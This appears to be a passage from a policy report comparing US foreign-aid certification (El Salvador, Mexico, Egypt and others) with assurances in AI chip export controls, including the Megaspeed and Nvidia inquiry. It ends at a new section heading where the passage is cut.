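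Clinton refused to certify Colombia in 1996 and 1997, mainly because of evidence that the Cali drug cartel had helped finance President Ernesto Samper's election campaign. He did so even though Colombian police had captured several of the cartel's leaders in 1995. Refusing to certify Mexico, a neighbour and major trading partner, would have harmed US interests more than refusing to certify Colombia, where anti-drug aid continued.

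Clinton could have used the national-interest provision for Mexico, as he did for Colombia in 1998. Aid could then have continued without a claim of full cooperation, but he would have had to declare publicly that the Mexican government had failed to cooperate fully. He issued a doubtful certificate even though this honest alternative was available, because using it would have strained relations with Mexico.

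With a yearly deadline, recipients also knew when a show of cooperation would help them most. In January 1996, weeks before that year's decision, Mexico arrested the head of the Gulf cartel and sent him to the United States. The timing may have been a coincidence, but a government that could choose when to make such an arrest had good reason to make it shortly before the decision.

In 2002 Congress reversed the default rule. Presidents now name only those countries that have "failed demonstrably" to make substantial efforts over the past year, and aid continues for the rest. Officials no longer have to vouch for a doubtful partner's cooperation, but this also means a borderline country can keep its aid without anyone certifying it. In September 2025 President Trump named Colombia for the first time since the new rule began, then waived the loss of aid.

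### Egypt and the routine waiver

Officials have a reason to avoid making a finding when a rule takes effect only if they make it. Egypt, for example, receives about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid. After the army overthrew President Mohamed Morsi in 2013, a law that cuts off aid to governments installed by a military coup appeared to apply. The Obama administration avoided applying it by declining to determine whether there had been a coup.

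The US administration suspended some deliveries to Egypt in October 2013, including 20 F-16s and 10 Apache helicopters, and made them conditional on "credible progress" towards an elected civilian government. *Smart Conditions* (Dalton, 2016) argues that the pressure failed because Washington feared losing a partner against terrorism, while Egypt could threaten to buy weapons elsewhere. Defence companies also lobbied for the aid. Much of it pays for American weapons, so releasing it benefits firms in the donor country as well as the recipient.

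Congress then made part of Egypt's aid depend on yearly certificates. *'Conditionality'*, an article by DAWN, a human rights group that opposes such conditions, quotes the 2021 version. Egypt had to be "taking sustained and effective steps" to protect rights and hold its security forces to account. Its steps on the rule of law had to be "in addition to steps taken during the previous calendar year", so officials could not cite the same old reform every year, as the Palestinian aid law arguably allows.

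Better-drafted conditions made little difference because the Secretary of State could waive them. For fiscal year 2019, the law held back $300 million in aid to Egypt. TIMEP, a research institute that studies the Middle East, reports that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo waived the conditions and released the money, citing Egypt's fight against terrorism and the US Navy's use of the Suez Canal. In the same decision, his department acknowledged that Egypt was restricting freedom of expression, association and assembly.

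Waiving the condition for Egypt was more honest than certifying Mexico, since nobody had to claim that Egypt was improving. But when waivers are easy and officials use them almost every year, the recipient learns that it need not meet the condition, which becomes a reporting exercise. If Congress makes waivers difficult, however, officials have more reason to stretch the facts so that they can certify.

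Officials also had options between full release and full refusal. The Biden administration withheld $130 million from Egypt in 2021, the same amount in 2022 and $85 million in 2023, then released the full amount in 2024. For part of the 2024 money it certified that Egypt had made progress in freeing political prisoners, and it waived the conditions on the rest. DAWN warns that rewarding such releases can encourage new arrests, because a government can always imprison more people to release before the next decision. Judging whether repression had eased in 2024 therefore required a count of everyone still in prison, because a count of releases would have shown progress either way.

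### Relying on the recipient's word

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 20 of February 2024 required countries receiving American weapons to give written assurances that they would follow the laws of war and would not arbitrarily restrict American-backed humanitarian aid. The Secretary of State had to find these assurances "credible and reliable". If a country gave no such assurances by the deadline, weapons transfers to it would pause.

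In its report to Congress on 10 May 2024, the administration covered seven countries in armed conflicts, including Israel, Ukraine and Nigeria. It concluded that it was reasonable to assess that Israel had used American weapons in Gaza in ways inconsistent with the laws of war or with best practice for protecting civilians. It also said that Israel had not supplied complete information about particular incidents, but it found Israel's assurances credible and reliable enough for transfers to continue.

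The two findings can both be true, because an assurance concerns future conduct and a government's intentions, and a past breach doesn't prove it worthless. But it is hard to say what would make an assurance unreliable if probable breaches and missing information don't. In the same month, Biden held back a shipment of 2,000-pound bombs because he opposed a planned offensive in the city of Rafah, but he did so outside the assurance procedure.

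The Trump administration rescinded the memorandum in February 2025. It could do so without a vote in Congress because the memorandum was a presidential directive, not a statute. A certification requirement based on executive policy may therefore not outlast the next election.

### The pressure to pay

These cases are famous partly because they went badly, so they may give too bleak a picture. The economist Jakob Svensson studied the problem more systematically in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done About It?* (2003) and found that the World Bank's payments depended very little on whether borrowers had carried out the reforms they promised.

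Svensson explains why even an honest official might pay a country that has not reformed. Suppose an official has $100 million reserved for one country, which has carried out none of its promised reforms. If the official refuses to pay, the money sits unspent, the country's people lose whatever good it might have done, and next year's budget request looks inflated. If the official pays, at least some clinics open. The threat to withhold the money made sense when the two sides agreed on the reforms, but carrying it out now seems to help nobody. Recipients can predict this, so they have less reason to reform.

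He proposed reserving money for a group of countries and dividing it according to their performance. If two countries share $200 million, an official who pays the one that broke its promises has to disappoint the one that kept them by giving it less. Comparing the two also helps show whether a failure came from bad luck or lack of effort.

In *The Political Economy of Conditionality*, Kilby (2009) compared World Bank payments with borrowers' economic performance and their alignment with the United States, the Bank's largest shareholder, as measured by United Nations votes. Payments tracked economic performance much more closely for countries that were not aligned with the United States. This suggests that the Bank enforced its conditions less strictly for countries that were aligned, though it does not show whether anyone asked for leniency, or who did.

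*Human Rights and US Foreign Aid* (Miller, 2011) examines American aid between 1977 and 2008. Under every administration from Reagan's onwards, governments with worse human rights records tended to receive more economic aid. Officials were not necessarily rewarding abuse, because poor countries often have both bad records and great need. During the Cold War, however, a better record did improve a government's chances of receiving military aid. The human rights laws of the time may therefore have restrained aid to ordinary recipients while failing with allies at war, such as El Salvador.

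### Scorecards from outside

Officials who want to give aid often also produce the evidence about the recipient. Trisko Darden cites research showing that the State Department's human rights reports criticised Cold War allies less than other countries. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency that began work in 2004, gets much of its evidence from outside bodies such as Freedom House, the World Health Organization and the World Bank. It uses this data to score poor countries on about 20 indicators of how they govern, invest in their people and manage their economies.

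To pass, a country must generally meet the standard on at least half the indicators, including control of corruption and at least one measure of democratic rights. On most indicators, the standard is the median for countries with similar incomes. The agency publishes the scorecards before its board chooses partners, so officials can't quietly replace an unfavourable figure.

The board, chaired by the Secretary of State, makes the final choice. Besides the scorecard, it may consider other information, the money available and the chance to reduce poverty, and it can pass over a country that qualifies or choose one that doesn't. In its first selection, in 2004, it chose Georgia, which had failed the corruption test, because a new government had come to power promising reform. This was partly a sensible correction, since the data described the old government. The same discretion also let the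 board support a new American friend.

Some discretion is hard to avoid. Indicators lag behind events, so a country can still score well just after a coup. When soldiers seized power in Mali in 2012, the agency ended its programme there without waiting for the scores to fall. The standard is also relative, so a country can fail because other countries improved, and one close to the median may pass or fail because of measurement error. The scorecard mainly provides a public starting point, so the board has to explain any departure from it.

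Outside measurements can also be compromised by the funding and politics of the organization that produces them. The agency's indicators once included data from the World Bank's *Doing Business* rankings, which the Bank abandoned in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for several countries. Investigators reported that the Bank's leaders had pressed staff to improve China's position while the Bank was seeking support for a capital increase.

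TIMEP proposes moving the judgement outside the administration. A commission of human rights experts, half chosen by the administration and half by Congress, would have to agree with the President before money went out. The commission could still be wrong, but unlike the administration, it would not also have to negotiate over the Suez Canal.

### What certificates achieved

Defenders of certification can point to how much information it produced. The El Salvador law required the President to "discuss fully and completely" the reasons for each finding. Every six months, officials had to defend those reasons at hearings, and human rights groups published their own accounts. The July 1983 intelligence assessment followed the wording of the certificate, condition by condition. Without the requirement, there might have been no formal record to judge the signers against.

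The certification requirement also gave diplomats leverage. Enders had opposed it but then told Congress it was useful for pressing the Salvadorans. The intelligence assessment said El Salvador's new defence minister supported moderate policies partly to satisfy American requirements. It also reported that an amnesty had freed more than 500 of 733 political prisoners. The 1993 panel agreed that certification may have provided leverage at first, but thought the process soon became mechanical because everyone could see that the administration would not cut off the aid.

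The Heritage Foundation's *Steady Progress in El Salvador* defended the January 1983 certificate differently, arguing that critics had asked the wrong question and that the fundamental one was whether Salvadorans would be better off with or without American involvement. That is a reasonable question for someone deciding whether to give aid, but Congress had asked the certifier whether the Salvadoran government met certain conditions. An official who thinks releasing aid will do more good than harm can easily start treating the case for continuing it as proof of compliance.

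Officials sometimes refused to certify, as in the case of Chile under General Pinochet. The 1981 law that required a certificate for El Salvador required a similar one for Chile.

| Recipient | What refusing would have put at risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| El Salvador, 1982–83 | An ally at war with guerrillas | Certified |
| Chile, 1982–89 | Relations with an anti-communist government that faced no comparable war | Not certified |
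| Pakistan, 1985–89 | The supply route to the Afghan resistance | Certified |
| Pakistan, 1990 | Much less, after the Soviet withdrawal | Refused |
| Mexico, 1997 | Relations with a neighbour and major trading partner | Certified |
| Colombia, 1996–97 | Less, because anti-drug aid could continue | Refused |

The signing model would predict this pattern, since the certifier had more to gain from releasing aid in the cases where officials signed. But six well-known cases can't establish a rule, and they differed in their facts as well as in the certifier's interests. For example, El Salvador held elections in 1982, while Pinochet remained in power in Chile.

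Aid to El Salvador also shows that a donor can become more willing to accept better evidence when its interests change. In 1989 soldiers murdered six Jesuit priests, their housekeeper and her daughter. A congressional task force under Representative Joe Moakley found that the Salvadoran military was responsible. According to Dalton, Congress then froze military aid, and a United Nations settlement ended the war in January 1992. The task force did not depend on the administration's account, and Washington had less to lose by believing its findings because the Cold War was ending.

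### How far the comparison with AI goes

Foreign aid is the closest precedent for cases where access to AI depends on a whole government's conduct. BIS's July 2026 reasons for easing chip exports to the United Arab Emirates, such as cooperation against Iran, resemble the reasons for supporting Pakistan in the 1980s. If the United States later had to certify that such an ally was acting against chip diversion, officials would face the same pressure to count any prosecution as progress, and they would be reluctant to issue a waiver that would insult the ally.

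The foreign aid precedent is much weaker for a numerical condition on one site. An auditor can count the chips that an operator rents to restricted companies, whereas El Salvador had to make a "concerted and significant effort", which nobody could count. A supplier also faces legal penalties for false statements to BIS, while the Presidents who signed the disputed aid certificates risked mainly embarrassment. A chip exporter could therefore probably interpret a precise limit less freely than those Presidents interpreted the aid conditions.

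The pressure to spend that Svensson describes may also be weaker for chips. An aid official who refuses one country may have nobody else to pay, whereas a chipmaker with a queue of buyers can sell to the next one. If the queue disappears, the pressure to approve doubtful buyers will be closer to what aid officials face.

Money is also much easier than chips to deliver in installments. If a donor promises $120 million in 12 monthly payments and discovers a false certificate after the third, it can withhold the remaining $90 million. A supplier that has delivered 10,000 chips in one shipment has nothing left to withhold. Rented computing power falls in between, because the operator can end the contract but can't take back a model that the tenant has already trained.

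Money is harder to follow because, as DAWN points out, each dollar of aid frees a dollar of the recipient's own money for something else. If the United States pays $50 million for border posts that Egypt would have built anyway, Egypt has $50 million more to spend on its secret police. A certificate that the American money went only to border posts would be accurate but almost useless. One answer is to reduce aid by the amount the recipient spends on the unwanted activity. According to DAWN, the United States cut Israel's loan guarantees in 2003 by $289.5 million, the amount Israel had spent on illegal settlements.

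Chips have serial numbers, so an inspector can track them individually, which an auditor cannot do with money. But computing power is partly interchangeable. An operator could move its ordinary customers onto newly delivered American chips and rent its older or foreign-made chips to a restricted company. The American chips would then help that company without running its software, and a condition that covers only the new chips would not cover this arrangement. The substitution is less complete than with money because the replacement chips may be slower.

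AI chips resemble weapons more than cash. The 1990 refusal to certify Pakistan kept undelivered F-16s out of the country but couldn't bring back those already there. A supplier can still withhold the spare parts that a fighter needs for decades. An AI chip needs far less from its maker over its useful life, so the supplier's leverage after delivery comes mostly from the buyer wanting the next generation of chips.

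Aid law could require a new certificate from the President every 180 days because each one controlled money or equipment that had not yet been sent. Repeated certification gives no such leverage over a model once its developer has published the weights, because there is nothing left to withhold.

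## Certification in export controls, from supercomputers to AI chips

Exporters who lie to BIS face legal penalties, and American officials have visited foreign buyers for decades to check what happened to controlled goods. Certificates should therefore be more reliable in export control than in foreign aid.

### Certificates, visits and approved buyers

An end-user certificate is a signed statement in which a buyer names the goods, describes where and how it will use them, and promises not to resell them without permission. For sensitive goods, the buyer's government often signs too. American rules, for example, require a statement from China's Ministry of Commerce for many licensed exports worth more than $50,000. Companies also require their own certificates. Nvidia makes buyers of high-end servers certify how and where they will use the machines and accept in-person inspections, according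 to *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a *New York Times* investigation reprinted in *The Business Times*.

A government's signature on a certificate is useful only if the government is honest. In 1999 Ukraine sold 68 tonnes of weapons based on a certificate in which Burkina Faso's presidential guard named Burkina Faso as the final user. UN investigators found that aircraft soon carried the weapons on to Liberia, which was under an arms embargo. The certificate was genuine, so checking the signature would not have revealed a problem.

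In a pre-licence check, BIS asks an American embassy or one of its own officers abroad to check whether a proposed buyer exists and has a plausible need for the goods. Even a short visit can be useful. In 2026 the Commerce Department approved a Chinese company called New Matrix to build Nvidia's H200 chips into servers. Reporters who visited its listed address that autumn found an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). At the time of the approval, the company's registered address was a compound where thousands of other firms exist on paper. Another approved assembler, Maginfra, had a small locked room with empty desks. This doesn't show that any chips were diverted, but it would have given a visitor good reason to ask who was behind the two companies.

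A post-shipment verification is a visit after delivery to check whether the goods are where the licence says they should be. American officers have no right to enter buildings in another country, so the host government has to consent. China agreed to a procedure in 1998, but its trade ministry ran the visits and could decide which ones to allow.

Since October 2022, host governments have had 60 days to allow a check before BIS starts to put the company on its Unverified List, which brings extra paperwork and ends the use of licence exceptions. After another 60 days, BIS starts to move the company to the Entity List. That December, BIS took about two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List because China had let the checks go ahead, and moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia had not. The deadline may not be the only reason China changed its mind, but it meant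 that refusing a visit would harm the host country's own companies.

| Tool | Who signs | Who checks | What the host government must permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-user certificate | The buyer, sometimes with its government | The exporter and the licensing officer, on paper | Nothing, unless it signs too |
| Pre-licence check | The visiting officer reports | Embassy staff or a BIS officer | A visit to the buyer |
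| Post-shipment verification | The visiting officer reports | Embassy staff or a BIS officer | A visit and a look at the goods |
| Validated end user | The buyer applies and US agencies approve it | The buyer keeps records and BIS reviews them | Reviews on site and, for data centres, an assurance of its own |

A validated end user is a foreign company that US agencies examine once, in advance. Exporters can then ship it listed goods without applying for a licence each time. BIS started the programme in 2007, for China, and extended it to data centres in October 2024. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the data centre's host country also had to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure". In January 2025 BIS split the data-centre programme into national status, which covered specified sites, and universal status, which let a company build in most of the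 world. A company with universal status could put up to 25 per cent of its controlled chips outside the United States and its close allies, but no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. It would have needed at least four such countries to use its full allowance.

Advance approval lets BIS examine a few large companies thoroughly instead of skimming thousands of applications. But a mistaken approval affects every later shipment to that company. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC was among the first five companies to get validated status in 2007, and in 2020 the United States put it on the Entity List because of the risk that its products would help the Chinese military. BIS can withdraw the status, but that stops only future deliveries.

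The November 2026 rule abolished the data-centre programme but kept the idea of preapproval for the United Arab Emirates. According to Holland & Knight, advanced chips going there now need a licence unless everyone in the transaction is on a list of preapproved entities.

### The supercomputer precedent

Supercomputers are the closest precedent for AI chips, because the same machine could forecast the weather or help design a nuclear weapon. In the mid-1980s the United States and Japan, which made nearly all supercomputers, agreed to attach safeguards to sales abroad. India wanted a Cray X-MP/24 to predict the monsoon. After long negotiations, the United States let it buy a smaller model, the X-MP/14, for agreed civilian work.

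A buyer had to accept a security plan, which could require guards, a list of approved users, limits on remote access, logs of the programs that ran and regular reports from the supplier. These plans covered use as well as location, which few conditions on AI chips do now. They were practical partly because each supercomputer cost millions of dollars and needed the maker's engineers, who could notice unapproved work. An AI data centre, by contrast, can run for years without Nvidia staff on site.

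In 1996 the Clinton administration relaxed the controls because much faster computers had become common. It sorted countries into four tiers and set limits in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of TPP. The third tier had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers there without a licence, but needed one to sell anything above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers. The exporter decided whether a buyer was civilian or military.

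That judgement soon went wrong. Silicon Graphics sold four computers to Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's two main nuclear weapons design centres. IBM's Russian subsidiary supplied computers that went to the other, Arzamas-16. The subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid a fine of $8.5 million. A Sun Microsystems computer sold through Hong Kong was found at a Chinese military institute and had to be returned. An exporter could have identified either Russian laboratory with very little research, but doing so would have lost it a quick sale.

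Congress responded in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 1998, which required exporters to give notice before shipping any machine above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to a third-tier country, and required the Commerce Department to visit every such machine after delivery. In the first year, officials visited only a minority of the few hundred machines covered, and hardly any of those in China.

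Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office, reported in 1998 that these visits could help detect whether a computer had been moved but did not establish what it was being used for. In 2004 it found that the problem extended well beyond computers. From 2000 to 2002 the Commerce Department had approved 7,680 licences for dual-use goods going to countries of concern, and had completed post-shipment checks on 428 of them, or about one in 18. Officials frequently did not check whether the buyer was obeying the licence conditions, often lacked the training to tell, and sometimes found that the buyer had never heard of the conditions. China in particular limited access. Bad results also had little effect on later licensing.

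Ordinary business servers passed the 2,000 threshold within a few years, so the law required officials to visit machines of no strategic interest. The November 2026 limit could become outdated in the same way, because exceeding it takes fewer chips with each new generation.

Checking AI chips is easier in one respect, because thousands of them sit in one building and one visit can cover them all. But the supercomputer visits failed mostly for lack of staff, training and access, and better hardware provides none of these. Refusing exports also had a drawback that chipmakers still cite. India began building its own supercomputers in the late 1980s after failing to get the American ones it wanted, and had a working machine by 1991.

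### Megaspeed and a supplier's assurance

The best-documented recent test of whether a supplier's assurances are reliable involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented out computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. No court has yet examined the case, and the company denies wrongdoing.

The most reliable facts come from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments on 17 November 2026, summarised in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). American authorities began investigating possible export violations in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation, which the statement publicly confirmed. *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling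 probe*, by Eastland and Diaz, reports that BIS also carried out an end-use check and interviewed a Megaspeed executive around June 2025.

In November 2025, five months after the no-sell decision, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Senators read this back to him when he testified under oath on 3 December 2026. He answered that the company's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed had diverted chips, and added, "I made statements that were truthful", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

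But Huang also told the committee that sales had stopped because Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed was unwilling to let it examine every box of servers, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Servers often stayed in their boxes for weeks or months before being installed. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on the list. Huang said he learned of this "sometime later" and could not recall when.

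If this testimony is right, "no diversion found" may have been literally true but badly misleading, because Nvidia had not been able to finish looking. Resistance to an inspection can itself be evidence of diversion. Suppose, using invented figures, that an inspector thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a customer is diverting chips, and that 60 per cent of diverters resist a full inspection compared with 10 per cent of honest firms. In 100 such cases, 12 diverters and 8 honest firms would resist. A customer's resistance would therefore raise the chance of diversion from 20 to 60 per cent, even if nobody had found a missing chip.

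In carefully worded prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed that Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them or would divert them. To prove this false, a prosecutor would have to establish what Nvidia believed about its customers and what Huang believed about Nvidia's beliefs, and evidence that a customer had smuggled chips would establish neither.

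Huang acknowledged that he had not told Nvidia's board or the government about his personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive, which was a conflict of interest. He said the general counsel decided to stop sales, so it is unclear how much the conflict affected Nvidia's vetting.

#### Deliveries after the block

According to shipping records obtained by the *New York Times*, hardware worth more than $800 million, most of it listed as containing Blackwell chips, reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm* reports that Nvidia saw some of the records and did not explain why the shipments continued. In a separate case in Taiwan, 74 Blackwell servers were worth nearly $40 million. At that price, $800 million would buy about 1,480 servers, or nearly 12,000 chips at eight to a server,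 slightly more than the shipment in the running example.

Nvidia's statements about Megaspeed are hard to reconcile. It told the *Financial Times* that it had blocked Megaspeed and a subsidiary in 2025, and that it refuses a sale by a server maker (OEM) "if one of our OEM customers identifies the company" as the buyer, as quoted in NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*. It has also argued that the Commerce Department gave it permission to ship to Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. If that permission existed and covered these deliveries, they may have been lawful. But then Teter's description of the block in November 2026 as still in force would be odd.

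The first answer also shows a weakness in any private block list, which works only if the server maker, who wants the sale, names the final buyer truthfully. Nvidia did not make the block public until November 2026, 17 months after imposing it. Until then, other suppliers could have kept selling to Megaspeed without knowing that Nvidia had stopped.

It isn't clear how much the government knew either. Huang could not confirm to senators whether Nvidia had told the Commerce Department about its concerns, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Representative Gregory Meeks said Teter described contacting the department about the Megaspeed executive after Singapore authorities had questioned her. A duty to report every refused inspection within a few days would have made clear what the government knew.

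#### How the vetting worked

Nvidia's rules for server makers could be exploited because they relied partly on a customer's corporate history, which is easy to verify but reveals little about a new owner. NDTV, relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that server makers had to show that their customers had three years of corporate records and no Chinese majority ownership. After the United States blacklisted the Chinese server maker Inspur, several of its clients in China allegedly turned to Century Huatong, a large Chinese gaming company whose executives allegedly planned to buy an offshore shell company and present it as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had begun as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming business.

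Nvidia had few people to look further, with about three dozen of its 42,000 employees working on global trade compliance, according to The Business Times. Huang told House members on 1 December that Teter was in charge of compliance. Meeks told reporters that Teter said the next day that no one person really was (Engadget's *US lawmakers say NVIDIA lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang's testimony*). Nvidia has since created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls. These changes make someone clearly responsible for a false assurance, but that person will still work for a company that profits from the sale.

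Megaspeed cited inspections as proof of its compliance. In December 2025 it announced that visits by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had "confirmed that there has been no evidence of any violations", according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China* (2026). By then Nvidia had been blocking the company for six months and the American investigation was still open. The public could not have known about the block, and when inspectors say nothing publicly, the inspected company can easily announce its own result.

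A host government can add its own export controls, as Malaysia has. Its trade ministry says Megaspeed's subsidiary could import AI chips without a permit but has needed one since July 2025 to send American chips to another country. The ministry never issued it one and is now working with customs to find out whether any chips left Malaysia, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Any such export since July 2025 would therefore have been illegal under Malaysian law, regardless of what American investigators can prove.

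Claims of actual smuggling still rest on press reports and leaked documents. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* is unusually clear about the limits of its evidence.

| Reported claim | Basis | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The Malaysian subsidiary imported $4.6 billion of hardware from one American server maker in a year | Trade data cited by NDTV | Where the hardware went next |
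| Indonesian police found racks without their chips at a Megaspeed subsidiary | A *Straits Times* report cited by NDTV | Whether the chips went to China or to another site |
| Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in deals, some with an Alibaba subsidiary | Company records described by Business Today | Who used the computing power, and whether any hardware went to China |

The deals with Alibaba's subsidiary were for computing power, so the chips could have stayed in Southeast Asia, where a location check would have passed all of them. One $1.52 billion order was for 440 Blackwell systems. If each system was a rack of 72 chips, as seems likely from the price, the order included about 31,700 chips, roughly 95 times the limit that BIS set in November 2026. Alibaba says its subsidiary never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions.

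BIS added Megaspeed, the Alibaba subsidiary and five other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. It cited a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion, which is not a finding that diversion took place. Congress has more hearings planned. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due to give a transcribed interview on 17 December, and the House Intelligence Committee had asked Huang to attend a classified briefing, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Huang's testimony in widening inquiry*.

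### What the government gains from approval

The US government also has a financial interest in the sales it approves. President Trump said in August 2025 that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for export approvals, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). He raised the share to 25 per cent for the H200. Nvidia must ship these chips from Taiwan to the United States, where the government collects a tariff on them, before sending them to China.

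The detour probably has a legal purpose. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export-control statute bars the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application. The fee ban keeps BIS, the licensing agency, from profiting when it approves an application. BIS does not receive the tariff revenue either, but the tariff gives the government as a whole a direct financial interest in approval.

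By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 a chip, one firm's full allowance would cost $2.25 billion and bring in about $560 million in tariffs, more than the $450 million the administration requested to run all of BIS for a year. Ten full allowances would bring in $5.6 billion.

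Some of the approvals look lenient. The Business Times reports that one licensed buyer, Yindun Cloud, works partly from a data centre whose owner serves a satellite programme for a Chinese defence bureau. Another, Shanghai Jiatang, grew out of a state chipmaker that supplies the military. Such ties don't prove that the military will use the chips, and BIS may have considered them. If it did, checks after delivery would matter more. According to Meeks, Teter told House members that he knew of no such checks by Nvidia on H200s in China.

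Diplomacy gives the government another reason to approve sales. In July 2025, when Washington let Nvidia resume sales of a weaker chip, the H20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the restrictions "a negotiating chip" in trade talks with China (Hawkins, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*, 2025). If a government restricts a chip to trade the restriction away, its later approval of sales is weak evidence that the chip has become safe to sell. The same motive can delay a blacklisting. Before Megaspeed, the Commerce Department had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025 (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). Trump defended Lutnick's delay over Megaspeed by saying he was being careful not to upset China.

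Deals with the Gulf states combine money and diplomacy. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates promised to invest in American data centres at least as big. An American security official who later reported a restricted tenant at the campus would put both the alliance and the investment in those data centres at risk.

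The Commerce Department's structure adds to the problem because the Secretary is responsible for both BIS, which restricts exports, and the International Trade Administration, which helps American companies sell abroad. Since 2025 the department has also been responsible for promoting exports of complete American AI systems. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy provide some protection because they can review licence applications and object, but this works less well when the President has already announced the sale.

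In November 2026, after Huang had resigned amid scrutiny of Megaspeed, Trump gave Nvidia's board something close to a certificate by assuring it that Huang's return would not threaten national security. The criminal investigation was still open, and Trump has acknowledged that a falling stock market was one of his reasons. Huang told senators that he had given $25 million towards the White House ballroom. Democrats have opened an inquiry into Nvidia's influence on the Commerce Department's investigation, but nobody has shown that the gift affected a licence.

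#### Evidence on the other side

The tariff has so far raised little. H200 sales to China made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, and Nvidia was assuming no Chinese sales in the next quarter. This weakens any claim that revenue has driven policy. Sales were low mainly because Beijing was slow to let its companies buy the chips, so the low sales are poor evidence of American restraint.

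The November 2026 rule is better evidence that an agency's financial interest doesn't settle how it will behave. The rule restricts a business that earns American companies a lot of money, and BIS presented it as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury takes in tariff revenue, yet its Secretary had complained publicly that Commerce "had the pen" on Megaspeed and hadn't used it. The same Secretary had described chip controls as a bargaining tool 16 months earlier.

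The timing favours a less flattering explanation. The government announced the rule days after the Megaspeed affair became a scandal, and used a procedure that let it skip advance public comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). In the signing model, exposure had suddenly become much more likely and more damaging, so officials who had gained from leaving Southeast Asian data centres alone now had more to lose by doing so. The threat of exposure should work this way, but here it took effect more than two years after the investigation began.

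### Aid and export controls compared

| | Foreign aid | AI chip exports |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The President or the Secretary of State | The buyer and the exporter, and then a BIS official who approves the licence |
| Who checks | Embassies and intelligence agencies | The exporter, and sometimes a BIS officer whom the host government admits |
| If nobody signs | Aid usually stops, but under the 2002 drug law it continues | The chips stay where a rule requires a licence, and otherwise go unless the exporter has knowledge of a violation |
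| Penalty for a false statement | Usually none beyond embarrassment | Fines, loss of export rights or prison for companies and their staff |

Export controls carry stronger penalties than foreign aid certification. The joint statement on Megaspeed cited 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Tom's Hardware, whereas the disputed aid certificates led to no legal penalties. But the penalties fall on companies, so export control is about as weak as foreign aid at the step where the government itself signs. An official who honestly but carelessly approves a firm with an empty office faces little more risk of punishment than the officials who certified Mexico's cooperation in 1997.

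Aid law makes certification more public than export control law does. Officials had to defend the El Salvador certificates at regular hearings, whereas chip licences are confidential. Outsiders learned about New Matrix months after the approval, from reporters who had found out its name and gone to look for it. If a list of approved buyers had been published, Chinese-speaking analysts could have searched the company registers in an afternoon, although exporters would object that such a list would also reveal their customers to competitors.

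The US embassy in San Salvador could collect evidence every day, but it worked for the government that wanted to send the aid. A BIS officer has less reason to want a particular sale, but may visit the site only once, on a date the host government has agreed to. The rest of the time, BIS relies on the operator and the supplier for information, and the Megaspeed case shows that a supplier can keep its doubts to itself for a long time.

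Some legislators would rather deny licences by default than improve certification. The SAFE Chips Act, which six senators introduced in December 2025, would require officials, for at least 30 months, to reject applications to export chips to China and other hostile states if the chips are more powerful than those already allowed there. It would also give Congress 30 days' notice of any change in the export rules, twice the notice it gets before aid goes to the Palestinian Authority. Nobody would have to certify anything about the most powerful chips, so an official who wanted a sale to go ahead could not approve it by interpreting the conditions loosely. But a harmless buyer in China could not get those chips, however good its evidence.

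## Making certificates harder to game

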